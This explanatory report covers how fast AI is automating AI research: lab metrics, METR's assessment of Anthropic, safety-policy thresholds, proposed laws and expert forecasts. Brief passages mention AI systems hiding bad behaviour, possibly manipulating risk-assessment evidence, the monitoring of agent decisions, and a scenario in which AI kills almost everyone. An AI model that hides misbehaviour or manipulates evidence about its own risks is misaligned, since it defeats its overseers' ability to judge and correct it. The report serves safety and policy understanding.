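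### The work that Claude finishes and the work it leads

Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds at what employees ask of it. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions and counts one as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which people intervened, so the two companies' rates can't be compared.

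Anthropic uses "open-ended" more narrowly than is usual in research, to mean problems with no clear specification, such as finding out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. The work was difficult, but an engineer had brought Claude the problem, and everyone could tell when the crashes stopped. Research often has no such clear sign of success. Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research sessions comes closer to testing judgement, but the company chose the sessions in which people had gone wrong.

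Employees also choose which tasks to give Claude. The success rate rises without any improvement in the model if they learn to avoid what it does badly, and it understates the improvement if they start to assign harder tasks. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in the rate.

In September Anthropic widened its measurements from single sessions to all of its research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work and that the company would publish such figures regularly.

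*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the grade just below full autonomy, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people supervise.

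In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 percent of the measured work. By August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months may exaggerate the change because the scale has only a few grades. If many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it. The method also depends on written records, so it could miss decisions that people still make, such as a researcher's decision over lunch to abandon an idea. The grader is also Claude, so the assessment is not independent.

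AI agents do so much work that reviewing it is becoming difficult. In August, Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software examines completed work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

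METR looked at how fast the models improved instead of how much work went into them. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

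Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, a condition that news reports tended to omit. For example, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

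Models could also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

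Kwa's calculation from lines of code gives almost the same number. The agreement is encouraging because the two estimates start from different data, but it could easily be a coincidence, since both have wide margins of error and come from METR staff.

Anthropic's estimate is similar, though its public wording made the gain sound smaller. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, which can't be distinguished from 2 with this much uncertainty. It suggested that "roughly two" would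 have been more informative.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it made them to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

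### What companies could measure instead

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for companies to track. They don't think any single metric is enough, but they expect the metrics to offset one another's weaknesses.

One of the most useful things companies could report is how their researchers spend their time. If AI takes over the coding, researchers should spend less time on it and more on whatever AI can't do. A record of their hours would show what that work is. It would also improve Kwa's calculation, which depends on the share of time that Anthropic's researchers now spend coding. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could write the time-tracking software.

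They also recommend tracking the number of researchers, how compute is divided between uses, and the "capital share", the part of research spending that goes on things like chips instead of people. A company that was replacing researchers with AI would probably see its capital share rise. But the share would also rise if the company bought more chips for larger training runs, so it has to be read alongside the hours and the headcount.

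Other metrics compare safety research with capabilities research. Automation could speed up capabilities research more, since safety is harder to measure and an AI system might hide its bad behaviour. A company could check for this difference by giving safety and capabilities teams the same survey, or by testing separately how well AI does each kind of research. Randomised trials would give better answers but take much more effort, and METR's experience suggests that many employees would refuse to give up their AI agents.

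Several of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI-assisted research needs and how much it gets. Companies could record which high-stakes decisions rely on AI, what agents may do without permission, and how many errors get past review. A rise in both the use of AI for important decisions and the defects in its work would be a warning sign that companies could not detect from either measure alone. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could use industry-wide totals.

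OpenAI used Epoch AI's six phases to sort its agents' tokens, while Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation scale to grade tasks, so nobody can compare their results directly. If both companies graded each phase on the same scale and reported how many hours people still spend on it, outsiders could see whether AI was taking over decisions about what to study or only doing more of the building.

So far, the companies choose what to publish. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'.

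## How safety policies define the threshold

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and under Anthropic's safety policy a doubling of that kind is a warning sign. Such a policy is a set of voluntary rules in which an AI company names the abilities it would consider dangerous and the precautions it would take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all include the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic intends its threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which is close to what Good predicted in 1965.

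Some of the first policies focused on a different danger, that a model might copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had a threshold for this in 2023, and OpenAI had a category called "model autonomy". In October 2024, Anthropic reduced self-copying to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. It reasoned that systems able to do this research could advance AI faster than the company could evaluate the new risks. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category in April 2025. Google DeepMind had included machine-learning research from the start, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) records.

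### Where each company draws the line

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model can also cross it if overall AI capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. For this second test, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

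If compute grows no faster than usual, doubling the overall rate of progress requires more than doubling the rate of software progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the software efficiency, a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, software efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three years of software progress in one. By Greenblatt's rough formula, that would take about 7.4 times as much research labour on the same chips. Anthropic's research staff said in March that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that were literally true, overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast by the same formula.

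Anthropic has reworded this threshold repeatedly. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has no separate level for entry-level work, although Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The February 2026 version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this meant the pace of AI progress, since readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity.

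The July revision addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but progress hasn't accelerated. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, since the existing trend might just continue. That fits the growth models, in which an explosion requires the growth rate to rise. But AI could therefore become indispensable to research without triggering this part of the threshold.

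OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. At that speed, an advance like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. The High level in the old "model autonomy" category was based on tasks in a working machine-learning codebase, so OpenAI has moved from measuring what a model can do to measuring how much it helps. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

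Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also set two levels. The "acceleration" level applies once AI has sped up AI development substantially compared with historical rates. The "automation" level applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The first version, from 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of acceleration. The 2025 version has no such number, which makes it harder for outsiders to show that Google has crossed the line. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April 2026 update merged this risk area with misalignment, the danger of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

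| Company | Junior or assistant level | Pace of progress | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped in the current version | Double, with further acceleration likely | Replaces all research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI | High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher | Critical: five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Critical: a superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | None | Substantially above historical rates | Replaces any team that works on improving AI |

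A company progressing at twice its old pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level could involve only a modest speed-up. If the assistant doubled each researcher's output, research would be only about 1.5 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula.

The measures also differ in how much warning they give. A company can test whether a model can replace a researcher before putting it to work, but it can observe faster progress only after the acceleration has begun. OpenAI's fivefold measure requires that acceleration to last several months. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

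### What happens after a crossing

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

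The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the AI-research threshold, it recommends security that would stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. It also recommends that developers show that their own employees, including the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards if other developers don't, but it does promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them have strong protections and it needs to catch up.

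Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI-development activities, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and pursue ambitious security research. Crossing the threshold would also create one firmer duty. If Anthropic removed so much from a public risk report that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions, it would have to give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for a public assessment.

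Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. In its policy, Anthropic treats that kind of dependence on AI as a danger. By the time a model crosses the threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

OpenAI requires stricter security for a model that reaches High in self-improvement. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. Google DeepMind (2025) requires a safety case, a detailed argument that the risks are manageable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels. For the AI-research levels, it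 extended this requirement to large-scale internal use. This matters because an intelligence explosion could begin in a laboratory without any product launch.

### What the companies have concluded about their models

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it wrote that confidently ruling out that ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later.

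One of those subjective sources was the staff survey that METR later judged weak evidence about overall risk. Using a survey is understandable when the tests are too easy, but employees have to judge whether a model could do a colleague's job, and their employer has a commercial interest in the answer.

By August, after the releases of Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the debate had shifted to the pace of progress. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. The policy's threshold requires the pace to have doubled on two comparisons. METR's later central estimates put progress at about twice its pace before October 2025, which meets one requirement, and about 1.7 times the pace it would have had without AI, which narrowly misses the other.

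That is too close to settle the question, because METR's estimate has a wide margin of error and covers only well-specified tasks. The earlier period may not be the right baseline either, since Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Someone also has to judge whether the trend is likely to accelerate further, which no benchmark can show.

OpenAI has relied more on tests. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three models in that family below High for self-improvement. OpenAI had by then replaced some older tests, because models were getting close to the top score on one and another included problems they couldn't solve under the test conditions.

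OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists five tests, which cover finding bugs in OpenAI's own experiments, writing fast code for its chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model with further training, and entering machine-learning competitions. The debugging test is the most realistic. Its 41 bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent, the equivalent of fixing 32 of them, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

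With only 41 bugs, chance alone could move such a score by about 13 percentage points in either direction, so a score near a threshold is weak evidence of which side the model is on. The tests also leave out much of the work of research. OpenAI cautions that speeding up a small training run doesn't show that a model can design and manage a very large one, and none of the five scored tasks requires the model to decide what is worth studying. They are reasonable tests for an assistant, which is what High describes, but they would be poor evidence that a model had reached Critical.

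Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating probably changed less inside the company than it would have a year before, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical in cybersecurity. In response, OpenAI had encrypted its saved copies of that model, isolated it more strictly and begun monitoring all its tool use. High is also far from full automation. It describes a mid-career assistant, one step above the automated research intern that OpenAI said in September it had.

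OpenAI also has an index that combines results from many tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* under the name "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". The name suggests a company version of the Epoch index that METR used at Anthropic. Such an index tracks how capable models are, so it could show faster progress but not whether AI caused it. A rise is weak evidence of self-improvement unless the company also publishes how much of its research AI does. To check the index, outsiders would need the list of tests, the score on each and the method of combining them.

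### Who makes the decision

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI itself decides whether it has crossed the line. For GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested biological and cybersecurity risks but not self-improvement. The essay calls for independent bodies to make these decisions, because a company that would have to stop development if it rated its model Critical has a strong reason not to do so. It also points out that OpenAI never defined what makes a research scientist "superhuman", although models already outperform people at many narrow tasks.

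The first objection still applied in September. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in their own fields, but all the self-improvement results came from OpenAI. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the final decision. Outside testing would be harder for self-improvement than for biology, because the most informative tasks come from confidential research. But METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that a company can give outsiders access to such material.

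*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar criticism of Google, whose framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review. Anthropic candidly concedes that the AI-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but a company that keeps revising a threshold as it gets close to it will attract suspicion even when it has a good reason for each revision.

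### Proposed laws

None of these policies legally requires a company to stop at the thresholds it has chosen. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would have to define recursive self-improvement carefully, because Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models to build the next ones.

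Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other federal proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule that covers only release wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model for its own research.

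The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to regulating an intelligence explosion directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government would need an agreed measure of that growth to enforce a limit, and the companies don't have one. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, and if progress doubled in speed, AI would advance in that time as much as it previously did in three years.

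## When experts expect the threshold

Some forecasters think AI will probably be able to do all of AI research within a year, while others expect nothing comparable before the middle of the century. If the earlier forecasts are right, a law that takes 18 months to take effect would come too late. The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. AI systems that can replace a company's programmers, replace its researchers, or beat people at all desk work could arrive years apart.

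### The record so far

Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, one of several early predictions whose dates have passed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. But the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, judges that early forecasts of this kind have held up surprisingly well. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all based their forecasts on how much computing the human brain does.

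More recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. Davidson's model of AI progress originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Expert panels have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although that meant solving only five of 15 problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance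 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026.

These misses are evidence about forecasters and about how hard AI is to build. They are little evidence for or against Good's argument, which concerns what happens after a machine can do the research, something nobody has yet observed. The panel was too cautious about benchmarks, but it may not be too cautious about open-ended research, because AI has improved faster at work that a computer can score.

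### Why the same evidence fits both camps

The CSET workshop in July 2025 brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that the leading companies already used their best models to build better ones, and that most participants expected this to increase. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was.

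Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that would level off with AI still worse than people in some important areas. The two groups made different assumptions about the work AI can't yet do. Those who expected rapid progress thought each newly automated task would speed up the automation of the next, so bottlenecks wouldn't last long. Those who expected a plateau thought AI had started with unusually easy tasks, ones that are simple to describe and check.

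If the share of research tasks that AI can do rose from 30 to 60 percent in a year, the fast camp would conclude that the feedback loop is gaining strength, while the slow camp would conclude that AI is running out of easy tasks sooner than expected. Both camps predicted the rise, so it wouldn't show which of them is right.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting strategy. This is a better test because the two camps disagree most about the later kinds of work. But clear evidence about strategy might come only shortly before full automation, leaving little time to act on it.

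### What the surveys asked

LEAP's best-known forecast is about a much broader milestone than automated AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the probability panellists gave that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in 2025 on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

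The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that the threshold would be reached. Assuming it is, the median expert's central date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

If AGI comes this century, experts see a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by the 80 percent chance that AGI comes this century gives rough overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent, so it would be wrong to report an even chance of AGI by 2050.

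The definition also allows AI research to be fully automated long before AGI. A system that did all of a company's research would not count as AGI if it was mediocre at accounting, or if the company never sold access to it. Still, someone who expected automated research in 2028 and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards would be very unlikely to choose 2050 for AGI. The median expert therefore seems to doubt at least one of those predictions.

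LEAP's late-2025 survey addressed an intelligence explosion more directly, but it used proxies such as programming scores, hiring and company value per employee. For example, the median expert expected people with at most a year's experience to remain about 7 percent of new hires at the top technology companies through 2040. This forecast will be easy to check, but companies can stop hiring beginners for many reasons besides automation. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked researchers about their own work, and they disagreed substantially about when AI would do all of it.

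Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move forecasts by decades. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through. Their answers also depended on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

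The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with a question that asked experts what share of their panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it. An expert who was sure progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given almost the same answer.

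Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, reports that 91 percent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

Anthropic's staff can see models before release, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously. But people who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to work there, and they may gain financially if investors share that expectation. A Nobel-level discovery also doesn't require automated research. AlphaFold 2 had already helped its makers win a Nobel Prize, although people directed the research.

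### From an automated coder to an automated researcher

The most detailed forecasts of the research threshold come from AI Futures Project. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes an intelligence explosion at a fictional American company. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains the sequence in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026). In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. It then takes over the rest of AI research and reaches superintelligence about a year after automating coding. In one ending, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and manages to control its AI.

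AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year, but its authors' median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2029.

The estimate of the explosion's speed starts with how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then allows for help from AI. If people would need ten years and AI made research 20 times as fast throughout, the step would take six months.

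In December 2025 the group replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, whose first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model originally estimated when this milestone would arrive from METR's time horizon, using an 80 percent success rate instead of 50. If AI can do three-hour tasks at that rate and an automated coder needs to do tasks that take a person a working year, the time horizon must double a little over nine times. That would take about three years if each doubling takes four months, or about two if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

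AI 2027 favours accelerating growth because its authors expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, tried steady doublings instead in December 2025, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

An automated coder can build experiments quickly, but it may not be good at choosing which ones to run. The model's next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human researcher's judgement, or "research taste". How soon this milestone follows depends on how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the company, how good AI's judgement already is, and how fast that judgement improves. Lifland assumes that the best researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median one.

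After that, the explosion depends on whether better judgement makes the next improvement arrive sooner. In the original *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed took about 70 percent as long as the one before. In the new model with Lifland's settings, the median doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before if only judgement improves. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. Progress could still accelerate in the other cases, because the model also includes growing compute. But AI Futures Project says that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, so the 38 percent mostly reflects what its authors believe.

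### Later, then sooner

The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Up to two years of that difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Most of the difference therefore came from improving the model rather than from disappointing progress in AI.

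AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizons had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

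In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and puts the automated coder's arrival around spring 2028.

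A large error in the estimate of the current speed-up would change this date by less than one might expect. If AI made programmers only 4 percent faster, which Kokotajlo considers close to the lowest plausible figure, the automated coder would arrive about two years later. If the speed-up doubled every ten months instead of every five, the delay would be almost as long. The five-month figure comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers may be biased, although a constant bias would distort the estimated growth rate less than the estimated size of the speed-up.

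All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But he chose the inputs for each method, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The group also compares real events with its scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. By August, the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. Publishing concrete predictions and checking them is good practice, but the group is grading its own predictions, and the result depends on which measures it includes.

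The largest change in forecasts came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. They consider this threshold reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months earlier than *AI 2027* projected.

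This conclusion relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, it alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast, which would probably put reality behind the scenario rather than ahead of it. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the forecast is about replacing researchers who choose their own questions. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

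### How much the forecasts should count

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, since a group's average can change just because its membership does. It shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. LEAP's members also came to expect more from AI, though their views changed far less. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose over nine months by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters.

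The two groups probably have different biases. AI Futures Project argues that most experts haven't thought much about when AGI will arrive, and LEAP's poor record on benchmarks suggests that its members don't follow the field closely enough. But people who make a career of forecasting an intelligence explosion probably found the idea convincing before they started. AI Futures Project also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while LEAP asks what will actually happen, including any delays from laws or wars.

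Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo relied partly on Lifland and Greenblatt to estimate how fast the coding speed-up was growing. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, an *AI 2027* author, are both named on the CSET workshop report. AI Futures Project gives some weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon, so any bias inside the companies can also affect outside forecasts. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones.

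Company dates should be read cautiously because they may be goals rather than forecasts. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher, for example, also helps it attract staff and money. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies count any help from AI in improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Two companies with similarly capable systems could therefore announce recursive self-improvement years apart.

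Even the forecast for 2027 may be hard to check when the year ends. A company could prefer having only AI researchers to having the best human researchers without AI, and still keep its human staff because having both is better. Outsiders would see no mass layoffs and would have to rely on the company's account of what its AI could do alone.
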